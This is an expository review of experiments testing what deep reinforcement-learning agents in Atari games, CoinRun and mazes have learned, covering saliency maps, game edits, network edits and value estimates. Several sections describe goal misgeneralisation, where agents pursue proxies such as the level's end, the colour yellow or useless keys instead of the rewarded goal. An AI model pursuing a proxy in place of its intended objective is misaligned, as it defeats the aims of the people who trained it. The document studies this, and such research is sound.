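- Intervention: E[V | do(N = 20)] = 12.9 for the pellet reader and 20.4 for the clock reader

The first line averages over moments when 20 pellets happen to be left, which in this corridor always come late in the game. The "do" in the second line means that we set the number of pellets ourselves. Our choice doesn't depend on the clock, so if the estimate changes with N, the pellets caused the change.

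### Editing the picture or editing the game

The game and the agent form a loop in which the console draws a picture from the game's record of where everything is, the network turns the picture into an action, and the action changes the record. A screen edit changes the picture after the console has drawn it, while a game-state intervention changes the record, from which the console then draws the picture as usual.

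If we paint over a cookie, any immediate change in the network's output must come from the picture, because nothing else has changed. But the console might never draw such a picture. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, raise this objection to saliency maps, most of which rely on changes to pixels. A network's response to a picture unlike any in its training may have little to do with how it normally plays.

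Changing the game itself avoids showing the agent screens the game could never produce, but it is hard to change only one thing. If we remove half of the cookies, the end of the level also comes closer and the next cookie may be further away. The correct value also changes, so we have to compare the new estimate with the return the agent then collects.

Atrey and colleagues distinguish three classes of intervention, all of which change the pixels:

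| Class | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Same | Same | Adding noise that people can't see but that changes the network's output |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Same | Mirroring the scene along a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Moving the player to a new position |

A fat-hand intervention is meant to change one thing but also changes others that matter, like a thick finger that presses two keys. Whether an intervention counts as fat-hand depends on the question. Mirroring the maze in Ms. Pac-Man preserves the number of cookies, so it should barely change the value estimate of a network that relies on that number. But mirroring would be a poor way to study whether the agent prefers the left side of the maze.

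Painting a whole object into the picture does not clearly fit the classification. A painted fish does not change the game, but anyone looking at the screen would say there is now a fish. Itaya and colleagues used edits of this kind in their 2021 study.

### Painted fish and painted oxygen

In Seaquest, Itaya and colleagues painted a fish back into the picture after the agent had destroyed one. The masks marked the new fish, and the submarine moved right and then attacked it. In a second edit, they painted in a full oxygen gauge before the submarine had refilled its tank. The submarine kept rising for the next two frames shown and dived in the two after that. They concluded that the fish and the amount of oxygen both contribute greatly to the agent's behaviour.

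The conclusion about the fish is plausible, especially since Mott and colleagues also saw their agent shoot at a painted fish. But their fish appeared at a time and place where fish never appear in training. The fish in the 2021 study appeared just after the agent had shot one, so the agent may have been about to fire again anyway.

The dive is harder to interpret, because a submarine that surfaces for air normally dives again after refilling its tank. The paper describes this one as rising to sea level before it dived. If it reached the surface, its real tank was filling up and it would probably have dived even without the painted gauge. The policy mask is better evidence, because it stopped marking the gauge in the first frame after the edit, as it normally does when the tank is full.

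An easy control would have been to save the game and the network's memory just before the edit, then continue twice from that point, once with the painted gauge and once without. If the submarine turned back early only when the gauge was painted full, the gauge would be the cause.

Neither edit directly tests the claim about score sources, because Itaya and colleagues report only the masks and the agent's behaviour, not value estimates. They did not try similar edits on the cookies in Ms. Pac-Man or the invaders in Space Invaders.

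Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, made similar edits with a Seaquest agent that has no memory beyond the last four frames. It was a publicly available agent that other developers had trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an actor-critic method that keeps each update to the policy small. They removed objects by filling the space with plain background, then checked which action the agent chose:

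| Removed from the picture | Action before | Action after |
|---|---|---|
| A shark | Moves down and fires | Moves down and right without firing |
| A diver | Moves up | Stops moving up |
| Half of a full oxygen bar | Dives | Stays at the surface |
| The right-hand end of the bar, while the tank is refilling | Waits at the surface | Starts moving |

The two results for oxygen don't fit together well. Staying at the surface makes sense if the bar is half empty. But a shorter bar while the tank is still refilling should be a reason to wait longer, and the submarine set off instead. Zuo and colleagues count both results as evidence that their saliency map had found the cause of the action. Both show that the action depended on the bar, but only the first is what we would expect from an agent that had learned what the bar means. Each result also comes from a single frame, with no control in which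 something else of the same size disappears, and the researchers report actions but not value estimates.

Zuo and colleagues also made a far bigger edit. They kept only the parts of the picture that their map marked and filled in the rest with background. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent chose the same action as before on 98.7% of test screens, compared with 46.1% when they used maps from the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. This is weaker evidence that the marked objects are the ones that matter than it seems, because the network that draws the maps was trained on this same task, with the agent's responses as feedback. It may have learned to produce whatever pattern makes the agent repeat its choice, whether or not the agent normally relies on those parts of the screen.

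### The tunnel, the score and the enemies

Atrey and colleagues tested whether people's explanations of saliency maps still hold when the game changes. They used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which an experimenter can place every object freely, and trained agents with A2C, a close relative of A3C. They put each explanation into a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which produces a certain behaviour. Then they changed the game in a way that shouldn't matter if the explanation were true.

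In Breakout, when the ball has broken a tunnel through the bricks, the saliency map is bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, the map should also be bright around a tunnel in a different place. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the whole pattern of bricks sideways. The map became dimmer around the tunnel when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. They then moved the ball and the paddle to the left as well, and the bright area still didn't follow the tunnel. The brightness seemed to depend heavily on location.

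This result shows that saliency maps don't highlight tunnels wherever they appear, but the agent may still aim at the tunnel it usually digs. An agent that has never practised with a tunnel elsewhere may be unable to use one. The test also measured only saliency, not where the agent sent the ball.

The second story came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player walks along the lines of a grid, avoids enemies and earns points for covering each stretch of line for the first time. The score display was often as bright on the map as the player, so perhaps the agent was using the score to keep track of where it was on its usual route. To test this, the researchers changed the displayed score in four ways:

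- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps;
- replacing it with a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps;
- fixing it at a single number for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected over the first 1,000 steps, usually because it died early. It did worst when the score display jumped around. The agent's play therefore depended on the display, and the map correctly marked it. But the display's saliency over time stayed close to normal, however badly the agent played. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant.

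In Amidar, the attention map looked much the same whether the agent was using the score successfully or being misled by it. This is a problem for the 2021 study's argument, which treats changes in a map over time as a sign of what the agent has learned.

The third story was that enemies become brighter on the map as they get closer to the player, because the agent has learned to watch out for nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues got this impression from watching the agent play. They measured the distance and saliency of all five enemies over 1,000 frames and found no consistent relationship. They then moved the enemies closer or further away and measured again.

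| Enemy | Correlation in ordinary play | Correlation when researchers moved the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 0.119 | −0.022 |
| Fourth | −0.275 | −0.028 |
| Fifth | 0.047 | −0.063 |

A negative number means that closer enemies were brighter. The researchers say that ordinary play showed no correlation, which seems too strong for the fourth enemy, where the correlation was modest but very unlikely to be due to chance. That correlation makes the experiment more useful, because it nearly vanished once the researchers set the distance themselves. Something else, perhaps the stage of the game or the player's position, must have made that enemy bright when it happened to be close.

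Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would not work well for repeated interventions on agents with a memory. This applies to Mask A3C, whose ConvLSTM layer gives it a memory. If we make several edits in the same game, the network's memory will hold a history that no real game could produce, and we can't tell which edit caused the latest change.

We can manage the problem by starting every test from the same saved game with the same saved memory. But any cookies we delete would still disappear without Pac-Man eating them, unless they were missing from the start of the episode.

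### Recolouring the bricks in Breakout

In Breakout, all the points come from bricks. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) found in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that whether a good agent's saliency map is brightest over the bricks depends on the training method.

They trained ten agents with each of four methods: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns instead of only the average. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the units of each earlier layer in turn, back to the pixels. For each agent, they added up the saliency over the bricks, the ball, the paddle and the score display.

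Early in training, saliency in all four kinds of agent shifted away from the bricks and the on-screen score towards the ball and the paddle, before the agents' scores improved much. Later, the share of saliency on the bricks rose to about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed at about 20% in A2C and PPO agents.

To see whether this difference mattered, the researchers changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in average reward:

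Δr = (reward with new colours − normal reward) / normal reward

A result of 0 means no change, and −1 means the agent no longer earned anything. As training went on, the result came close to −1 for DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO agents. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changed a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any agent.

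The control makes this one of the more convincing uses of a saliency map, because it rules out the explanation that DQN agents can't cope with any change to the picture. The comparison also shows that an agent can score well with little saliency on the objects that give points. A2C, PPO and QR-DQN agents all scored around 400, and DQN agents only about 200. An agent can do well in Breakout without looking closely at the bricks, because it will hit them as long as it keeps returning the ball.

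The DQN agents earned less than the A2C agents and failed when the bricks changed colour. Yet by the reasoning in the 2021 study, we would probably say that the DQN agents had recognised the bricks as the source of their score, and we would be less sure about the A2C agents. Relying heavily on an object that gives points can be a weakness if the network relies on details of the object's appearance that are unrelated to the points.

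Because the bricks stayed in place, the A2C and PPO agents may have used their positions without depending on their colour. In these agents, the map is for a layer that feeds both the policy and the value estimate, so the value estimate alone could depend on the bricks more than the 20% figure indicates. That figure also depends on the mapping method. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, gave the bricks a larger share in A2C and PPO agents, although DQN and QR-DQN agents favoured the bricks with every method.

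Beylier and colleagues traced part of the difference to the replay buffer, the store of past experience from which DQN and QR-DQN agents learn repeatedly. The share of saliency on the bricks was about 25% with small buffers and about 60% with large ones. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks, though the effect was weaker for QR-DQN. A training setting unrelated to the game's rules can therefore change how much a network depends on the objects that earn points.

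A similar experiment by Blüml and colleagues had a different outcome. When they turned all the bricks red, a DQN agent's score went from 123 to 144, well within the uncertainty, and a PPO agent's went from 391 to 413. The score of an agent trained with i-DQN, another variant of DQN, dropped from 259 to 103. Such agents usually see a greyscale picture, so the effect of a new colour depends on how much it changes the bricks' brightness, which may have differed between the two studies.

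When Blüml and colleagues coloured the paddle and the ball red, the scores of the DQN and PPO agents both fell to 4. Human players, who averaged only 8 points in the normal game, scored 10 with the new colours. The paddle and the ball earn no points by themselves, but an agent that can't track them will soon lose the ball.

### Value estimates on an altered board

Few of these experiments recorded value estimates. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recorded them for a DQN agent playing Amidar. They rebuilt the game so they could change the board before play began, for example by moving the player, adding or removing things, or marking stretches of line as already covered.

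The researchers covered between one and four of the board's 88 stretches of line in advance, so the agent could no longer earn points from them. This should make little difference to an agent that has learned that covering lines earns points, since at least 84 stretches are left and the level is slightly closer to completion. But in one example, covering a single stretch in advance cut the agent's total reward by a factor of ten. On the altered boards, the agent mostly stood still and often lost the game without covering any line.

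An agent trained on boards with some lines already covered collected 77% as much reward as the original agent did on the normal board, so the boards themselves were not the problem.

Witty and colleagues measured the error in the agent's value estimates by subtracting the return it collected from the return it had predicted. The errors were small and about as often positive as negative on the normal board, but the agent always predicted too much on the altered boards. It collected less reward in the kinds of test where it overestimated more.

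A value estimate that is accurate in ordinary play may therefore still not respond sensibly when someone changes the things that earn points. Itaya and colleagues had only value curves from ordinary play.

However, the overestimates don't prove that the network didn't use the lines. With 84 or more lines still uncovered, a network that counted lines would also have predicted a high return, and it would have been wrong only because the agent then failed to move. Testing whether the estimate depends on the lines would require covering many of them, especially those near the player, and measuring how far the estimate falls.

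Lines never start out covered in the normal game, so these boards were unlike anything in the agent's training. An agent could have learned that uncovered lines are worth points in the situations it usually meets and still fail on a strange board. Bad play on an altered board therefore has several possible explanations, though good play is strong evidence that the agent has learned something general.

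Starting each training game with 50 random moves made training more varied, and the resulting agent collected almost twice as much reward on the altered boards as the original agent. This fits the corridor argument that varied play makes a network more likely to rely on the objects themselves.

### New mazes and missing enemies

Blüml and colleagues tested Atari agents with the broadest set of game-state interventions. They changed 17 games by overwriting parts of the console's memory, choosing changes they expected to make the games easier or leave them about as difficult. To check this, they had 128 people each play one of 15 games, first in its normal form and then with a change. The table gives average scores for two of the agents and for these players.

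| Game and change | PPO, normal | PPO, changed | DQN, normal | DQN, changed | People, normal | People, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 | 357 | 4,232 | 602 | 997 | 674 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 1,406 | 1,158 | 4,173 | 475 | 238 | 287 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 13,525 | 0 | 9,669 | 19 | 460 | 2,431 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 | 0 | 5,916 | 268 | 2,626 | 12,192 |

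The researchers conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts. The human scores partly support this conclusion, since people who had played for only about half an hour usually adapted easily. But the four games don't all show the same thing about what the agents had learned.

Ms. Pac-Man comes closest to testing whether an agent pursues cookies, because cookies still give points in the new maze. The PPO agent's lead over random play, which scores about 200 there, shrank by 98% and the DQN agent's by 90%, compared with 37% for people. An agent that had learned to seek out cookies in any maze should have done better. These agents had probably learned routes that work in one maze, though the new maze also looks different and requires new ways to escape ghosts. Nobody has reported running Mask A3C in a different maze.

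In Space Invaders, the change moved only the shields, which give no points. The DQN agent's score fell by almost nine-tenths, and moving the shields by a single pixel was enough to reduce it from 4,173 to 1,314. The PPO agent was barely affected, and an agent trained with IMPALA, a large-scale actor-critic method, still scored 8,252, down from 11,514, after the shields moved three pixels. The DQN agent's way of shooting the invaders depended on exactly where the shields were, although its value estimate may well have depended on the invaders.

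In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who climbs towards her joey and can earn points by reaching it, collecting fruit or punching monkeys. The PPO agent scored nothing when the monkeys and falling coconuts were removed, even though nothing then blocked its way to the joey. Blüml and colleagues say that agents in this game put killing enemies ahead of rescuing the joey. If so, the agent had learned a real source of points, but presumably not the one the game's designers intended.

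The same may be true in Seaquest. Without enemies, a player can earn points only by rescuing divers, and people did this so well that their scores more than quadrupled. The PPO agent scored 0, as we would expect if it had earned all its points by shooting and had never learned to use the divers. The agent failed to adapt, but its score is not evidence that it relied on a proxy cue, and it could have correctly learned where its points came from.

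The value estimate, V, could help to decide between these explanations, but Blüml and colleagues report only scores. We could let the agent play for several seconds in the empty sea, with a full tank of oxygen, and record V. If V fell almost to zero, the network's prediction of reward would depend on the enemies. If V stayed high while no reward arrived, the network would be predicting reward from something else, such as the oxygen gauge.

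## Experiments that change what is rewarded

Changing the screen or the game can show that a network depends on an object, but not that it does so because the object adds to the score. Testing the reason requires training agents on games that look alike but reward different things.

Let D be the drop in the value estimate when we delete some cookies from the screen:

D = V(with the cookies) − V(without them)

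Suppose D is 8 for an agent trained in the ordinary way, and 6 for an agent trained with cookies that earn nothing. Both networks depend on cookies, but payment accounts for only 2 of the 8. The other 6 must come from whatever else the cookies reveal, such as how close the level is to its end. The dependence claim is about whether D differs from zero, and the payment claim is about whether D changes with the training reward. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because agents trained on different rewards also play differently, and V depends on the policy.)

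We can test the pursuit claim without retraining, by putting the object somewhere the agent wouldn't otherwise go.

### Pong with a second ball

Beylier and colleagues, who also ran the Breakout recolouring test, wrote three versions of Pong to find out how reward affects saliency. In all of them, the agent earns 1 when the first ball gets past the opponent and loses 1 when that ball gets past the agent. They differ in the second ball:

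| Version | Movement of the second ball | Reward for the second ball |
|---|---|---|
| One ball | No second ball | None |
| Distractor | Bounces off both paddles | None |
| Dual | Bounces off the agent's paddle, passes through the opponent's | +1 for a hit, −1 for a miss |

Both balls start in the middle and travel towards the same side, one upwards and one downwards, so the agent has to choose which to hit first.

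The researchers trained 50 agents on each version with A2C and added up the saliency on each object. In the one-ball version, saliency was concentrated on the ball. The first ball had more saliency than the second in the distractor version, but less in the dual version. This may be because a hit on the second ball earns a reward at once, while a hit on the first earns one only if the opponent then misses.

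To measure how consistent the difference was, they compared the saliency profiles of all the distractor and dual agents with one another, which gave 2,500 pairs of agents from different versions and 2,450 from the same version. They ranked the pairs by how much the two profiles differed and calculated a separation score, R, which is 0 if pairs from different versions differ no more than pairs from the same version, and 1 if they always differ more. R was 0.97, so an agent's profile was nearly always enough to tell which game it had learned. R does not measure how large the difference is, and it covers the paddles and score displays as well as the balls.

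In *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (2024), Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials apiece. Both balls reached the agent's side at the same moment, further apart than the length of the paddle, so the agent could hit only one. The agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency.

This is good support for the idea behind the 2021 study. Changing what was rewarded changed both the saliency and the play of dozens of agents, and the preference for one ball or the other also appeared with three other mapping methods. A map can evidently contain information about what an agent learned to play for.

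But the distractor agents' maps also showed some saliency on the second ball, and the agents sometimes played it, although it had never earned them anything. By the reasoning of the 2021 study, we would wrongly conclude that these agents had recognised the second ball as a source of score. The map of a single distractor agent would have been misleading, and the useful evidence came from comparing agents trained on different rewards.

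Perhaps the distractor agents sometimes couldn't tell the balls apart. One ball is light grey and the other yellow, but the agents see a greyscale picture. By the usual conversion formula, the balls have a brightness of 236 and about 226, on a scale that goes up to 255. In the distractor version they also follow the same rules of movement. (The opponent's paddle follows only the first ball, so it would have been a useful clue.)

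As a control, the researchers swapped the balls' colours and trained 20 new agents per version. The saliency pattern stayed the same, so the preference doesn't come from one ball being slightly brighter. Because these agents learned with the new colours from the start, the control doesn't show how a trained agent tells the balls apart. Swapping the colours after training would test that better.

The distractor and dual versions also differ in more than the reward, since the second ball passes through the opponent's paddle in only one of them. In a separate experiment with three agents per setting, Beylier and colleagues sped up the ball without changing the rewards, and saliency on the agent's own paddle rose substantially. Movement may therefore explain some of the difference in results between the versions, though reward is still the more natural explanation for which ball the agents chose.

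As in the Breakout test, the saliency wasn't computed for the value estimate alone, and the trials measured how the agent played. The important gap for our purposes is that nobody deleted the second ball from the screen and compared the change in V between versions, which would address the 2021 study's claim about reward.

### Buttons that stay in place

Even an object that yields reward may get little attention if it never moves. Beylier and colleagues trained a simulated human arm to press one of four buttons, depending on the colour of a display. The agent received an image and signals about its joints. While the buttons stayed in place, it relied more on the joint signals than on the image. When the researchers randomly shifted the buttons by 10 centimetres during training, saliency on the buttons rose.

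The increase was statistically significant with the main mapping method but not with gradient maps, and the agents with moving buttons did much worse at the task. The explanation is still plausible, because although pressing the correct button was rewarded in both versions, an arm can reach a button that never moves largely by repeating a learned movement.

The cookies in a given Ms. Pac-Man maze also always start in the same places, but which ones remain later depends on the agent's route. Looking at them is therefore more useful to the network than looking at fixed buttons is to the arm. How much more useful depends on how much the route varies.

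### What a CoinRun agent's value estimate responded to

CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and buzzsaws, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the right end. The value estimate is therefore the agent's predicted chance of getting the coin, slightly discounted for delay.

Researchers have traced one CoinRun agent's value estimate back to the objects on the screen in unusual detail. They took a hidden layer of the network, raised its activations in small steps from zero to their actual values, and added up how much each activation changed V along the way. The contributions satisfy

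sum of contributions = V(screen) − V(layer set to zero)

These contributions have a sign and add up to a known total, so they avoid two weaknesses of the value mask in the 2021 study. Coins usually raised the estimate, while buzzsaws and enemies usually lowered it. The network's mistakes fitted this pattern. The estimate once rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network apparently mistook a yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin.

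The researchers then tested their account by changing the network's weights so that later layers no longer received the feature for a particular hazard. They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels lost to buzzsaws | Levels lost to enemies moving left |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.37% | 0.16% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% |

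Each edit mainly affected the intended hazard, which is strong evidence that the researchers had identified what those features do. But the edits only partly blinded the agent. When the researchers instead made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the unedited agent lost 32% of levels to them, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

However, they blinded the network only to hazards, not to the coin, and they counted lost levels instead of measuring V. They also pointed out that contributions are ambiguous when two things always appear together, as the coin and a long wall do at the end of every level. If V should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could forecast equally well by adding 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or by adding 3 for the coin and subtracting 1 for the wall.

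Another of their agents, trained on only 100 fixed levels, behaved much like the clock reader in the corridor example. Its value estimate rose smoothly as it played, which suggested that it had memorised how many steps remained. Agents trained on 100 levels completed nearly all of them but less than two-thirds of new levels.

### Moving the coin

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on new levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

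The agent did not pursue the coin, although the coin was the only thing that had ever earned it a reward. Researchers now call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a changed setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Because the agent still played well, we can't blame the result on an inability to handle an unfamiliar screen, as we could when Ms. Pac-Man agents failed in a new maze.

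An agent that runs to the right will bump into many coins by accident, so the number of coins it collects is a poor measure of whether it is pursuing them. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for the paper's baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

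The failure depends heavily on where the coin is placed during training. Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels. Agents trained with a larger share of these levels ran past the coin to the end less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a separate replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level.

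This is encouraging for the claim about cookies. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level, whereas an Atari agent sees many different arrangements of remaining cookies, at least while it is still exploring. The agent therefore has some chance to learn that rewards arrive when Pac-Man eats a cookie, rather than when he passes through that part of the maze.

### The wall and the value estimate

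An agent could run past the coin even though its value estimate, V, depends on the coin. In the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues checked for this by comparing V across 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. V was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference to V at any stage.

Even the dependence claim therefore fails for this value estimate, and the payment claim fails with it. In training, V still forecast reward from coins, because nothing else gave reward, but the network based that forecast on the end of the level.

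Their gradient maps were less informative than this simple comparison. The coin was sometimes bright, but the end wall was at least as bright. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't use the maps alone to rule out that the coin mattered.

The result seems to contradict the earlier analysis, in which coins raised the value estimate, but the earlier agent had a different network, trained for about ten times as many steps, and played a slightly different version of the game. The researchers who moved the coin also tested the earlier agent in their altered levels, and it ran past the coin too. When they traced its value estimate in those levels, the coin generally no longer contributed positively.

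The earlier network may have learned to detect a coin in its usual surroundings, which would reconcile the findings. The shape it mistook for a coin was beside a wall, which fits this explanation. A network can thus depend on an object in every screen from ordinary play and still not respond to it in a new place. If the same were true of cookies in Ms. Pac-Man, deleting them from their usual corridors would lower V, but adding them elsewhere might not raise it.

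Koch and colleagues then changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The value estimate V was highest just before the wall, where the coin normally is. The agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. An agent whose goal was to be where its value estimate was highest would have stopped just before the wall or come back.

The policy and the value estimate had learned different proxies for the coin. The policy had learned to move right, while the value estimate was high when the agent was at the wall. This is direct evidence that an agent's value estimate doesn't reliably show what the agent pursues.

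### Yellow, or a gem?

In CoinRun, the agent could have learned to pursue a place instead of the coin. Koch and colleagues also set up a maze to test whether an agent had learned to pursue an object's color or its shape. They trained the agent to reach a yellow gem, placed at random in each maze, and then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from occasionally getting stuck, it always went to the yellow star.

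Since the objects appeared in random places, a memorised route can't explain this, and the agent was clearly heading for something it could see. That could have been the gem or the colour yellow, because both had been rewarded equally in training. The claim that the agent has learned what earns reward describes the object as people would, and the network may have divided up the picture differently.

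The 2022 version replaced the gem with a yellow line, then tested the agent on a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent again went for yellow. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. They noticed that shrinking the image for the agent had made the line invisible about half of the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. After they redrew both objects to remove this difference, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

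Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents' choices depended on which colour channel they had learned to use, rather than on a simple preference for colour over shape. The image reaches the network as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent could learn to find a yellow line in either grid or both. When the choice was between a green line and a yellow gem, many agents chose the line and others the gem. Those that chose the line may have learned to use the green grid, where a green line looks just like the yellow line from training. An agent that had learned to use the red grid would go for the gem, because in that grid the gem is as bright as the yellow line was and a green line is dark.

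On plain black backgrounds, agents trained on a yellow line split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one, though many had no strong preference. The preference for green over red explained 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so the choice of grid explains much of that variation but not all of it. One agent ranked the green line first, then the red line, then the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

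The agents within an experiment differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the mazes it trains on. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable yet strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

This is a problem for any conclusion drawn from a single trained network, such as the best run that Itaya and colleagues reported. Even if that agent had learned exactly what cookies are for, another run might have learned something different and scored about as well.

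### Chasing keys

Another game from Koch and colleagues is a useful parallel to oxygen in Seaquest. The agent collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was needed, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already held. It was pursuing the keys, although collecting them had never earned any reward. An agent may therefore pursue an object intently because the object used to be useful for getting reward, just as a submarine may seek oxygen without earning points for it.

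### Changing the network instead of the game

Moving an object shows whether an agent follows it, but not what happens inside the network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the inside of a network trained to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right.

Koch and colleagues had found that an agent trained with the cheese always in the corner ignored it when they moved it. The agent trained with the cheese in a 5-by-5 area was less consistent. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. It was more likely to do so when the straight-line distance to the cheese was short, even after accounting for path length. Whether this agent pursues cheese therefore depends on the maze.

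Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network seemed to track the cheese. A channel is a grid of activations laid out like the screen. The researchers ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations in those 11 channels with the ones from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the decisive junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

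The second figure is the control that makes the experiment persuasive. Replacing the channels disturbs the network in both cases, but the effect is much larger when it changes the apparent location of the cheese. We shouldn't expect the first figure to be 100%, since the best move at a junction is often the same for two different cheese locations. The second figure isn't zero, which suggests that the channels also carry other information.

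Setting just one of that layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often made the agent go to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. This tended to work better for places near the path to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively than any of the edits, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

The edits are good evidence that the agent's movements depend partly on where its network represents the cheese, which an attention map can't show. They support a limited version of the pursuit claim. They don't test the payment claim, because the researchers never changed the reward, and they studied the policy rather than a value estimate. For a similar test in Ms. Pac-Man, researchers could look for channels in the value branch that track cookies, edit them to represent a cookie in an empty corridor, and see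 whether V rises.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports preliminary research on changing an agent's reward after training. The agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, where it earns rewards for a range of achievements. The researcher trained it further on new rewards, for example only for killing cows or only for making torches, while discouraging large changes to its weights. Copying the most-changed weights (between 500 and 50,000 out of 5 million) into the original agent was enough to make it do as well on the new task as the retrained agent.

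The weights that changed most overlapped considerably between repeated runs with the same reward, so they seem related to the task. But the researcher found no sign that the agent kept track of a current goal. Simple predictors trained on its internal activations could forecast its next achievement, or the next item it would gather, but predictors trained on the raw game information did just as well. The researcher thinks the new rewards strengthened immediate reactions to things like cows rather than long-term planning.

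If that is right, an agent can learn to pursue cows because they earn points without having any separate record that cows are the source of its score. The claim that it pursues cows because they earn points could then be true as a description of how training shaped it, even if nothing in the network could be identified as knowledge of where the score comes from.

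## How people read these maps

Almost everyone who interprets an agent's map already knows the rules of the game, so plausible interpretations are easy to produce and need testing. Atrey and colleagues tested several popular interpretations by changing the games, and also counted how often other researchers test theirs.

A survey of 90 papers that cited the work behind four kinds of saliency map found 11 that used maps to make claims about agents, 46 claims in all. In every claim, the papers treated the bright areas as showing what the agent was focusing on. Forty claims (87%) also explained what the agent had learned or why it acted as it did, but only three of the 46 (7%) came with further experimental evidence.

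| Kind of map | Claims | With an explanation | With further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Whole objects masked | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Built-in attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |

The survey is older than the 2021 study, whose claim about cookies would have been another untested explanation based on built-in attention.

All three tested claims were about something the agent had failed to learn. Annasamy and Sycara (2019) suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they added a pellet right next to it. The agent didn't eat the pellet and kept making its usual moves. Their Space Invaders agent preferred to shoot from the far left. When they turned the invaders' triangular formation around, it kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues (2018) generated Seaquest screens to which an agent's network gave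 high values. Many showed low oxygen, even when the high value was for an action other than going up. They concluded that the agent hadn't learned to surface, and when they let it play, it mostly died of suffocation.

The extra pellet is close to the test of pursuit needed to check the claim about the cookie, and this agent did not pursue the pellet. Researchers may be more likely to check an interpretation that surprises them than one in which the agent seems to play as they would.

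### Why the claims are hard to check

Atrey and colleagues blame subjectivity, unfalsifiable wording and cognitive bias. A saliency map gives a number for each pixel but doesn't define "aiming" or "recognising", so two people can describe the same map differently, with no measurement to settle who is right.

Atrey and colleagues give an example of wording they consider unfalsifiable. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues doubt that any observation could show this to be false. The claim could probably be made testable by replacing the diver with an enemy in the same place and checking whether the network's output stays about the same, but the original wording doesn't commit anyone to that prediction. The conclusions about oxygen in Seaquest have the same problem, since Itaya and colleagues inferred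 recognition from opposite patterns on the gauge.

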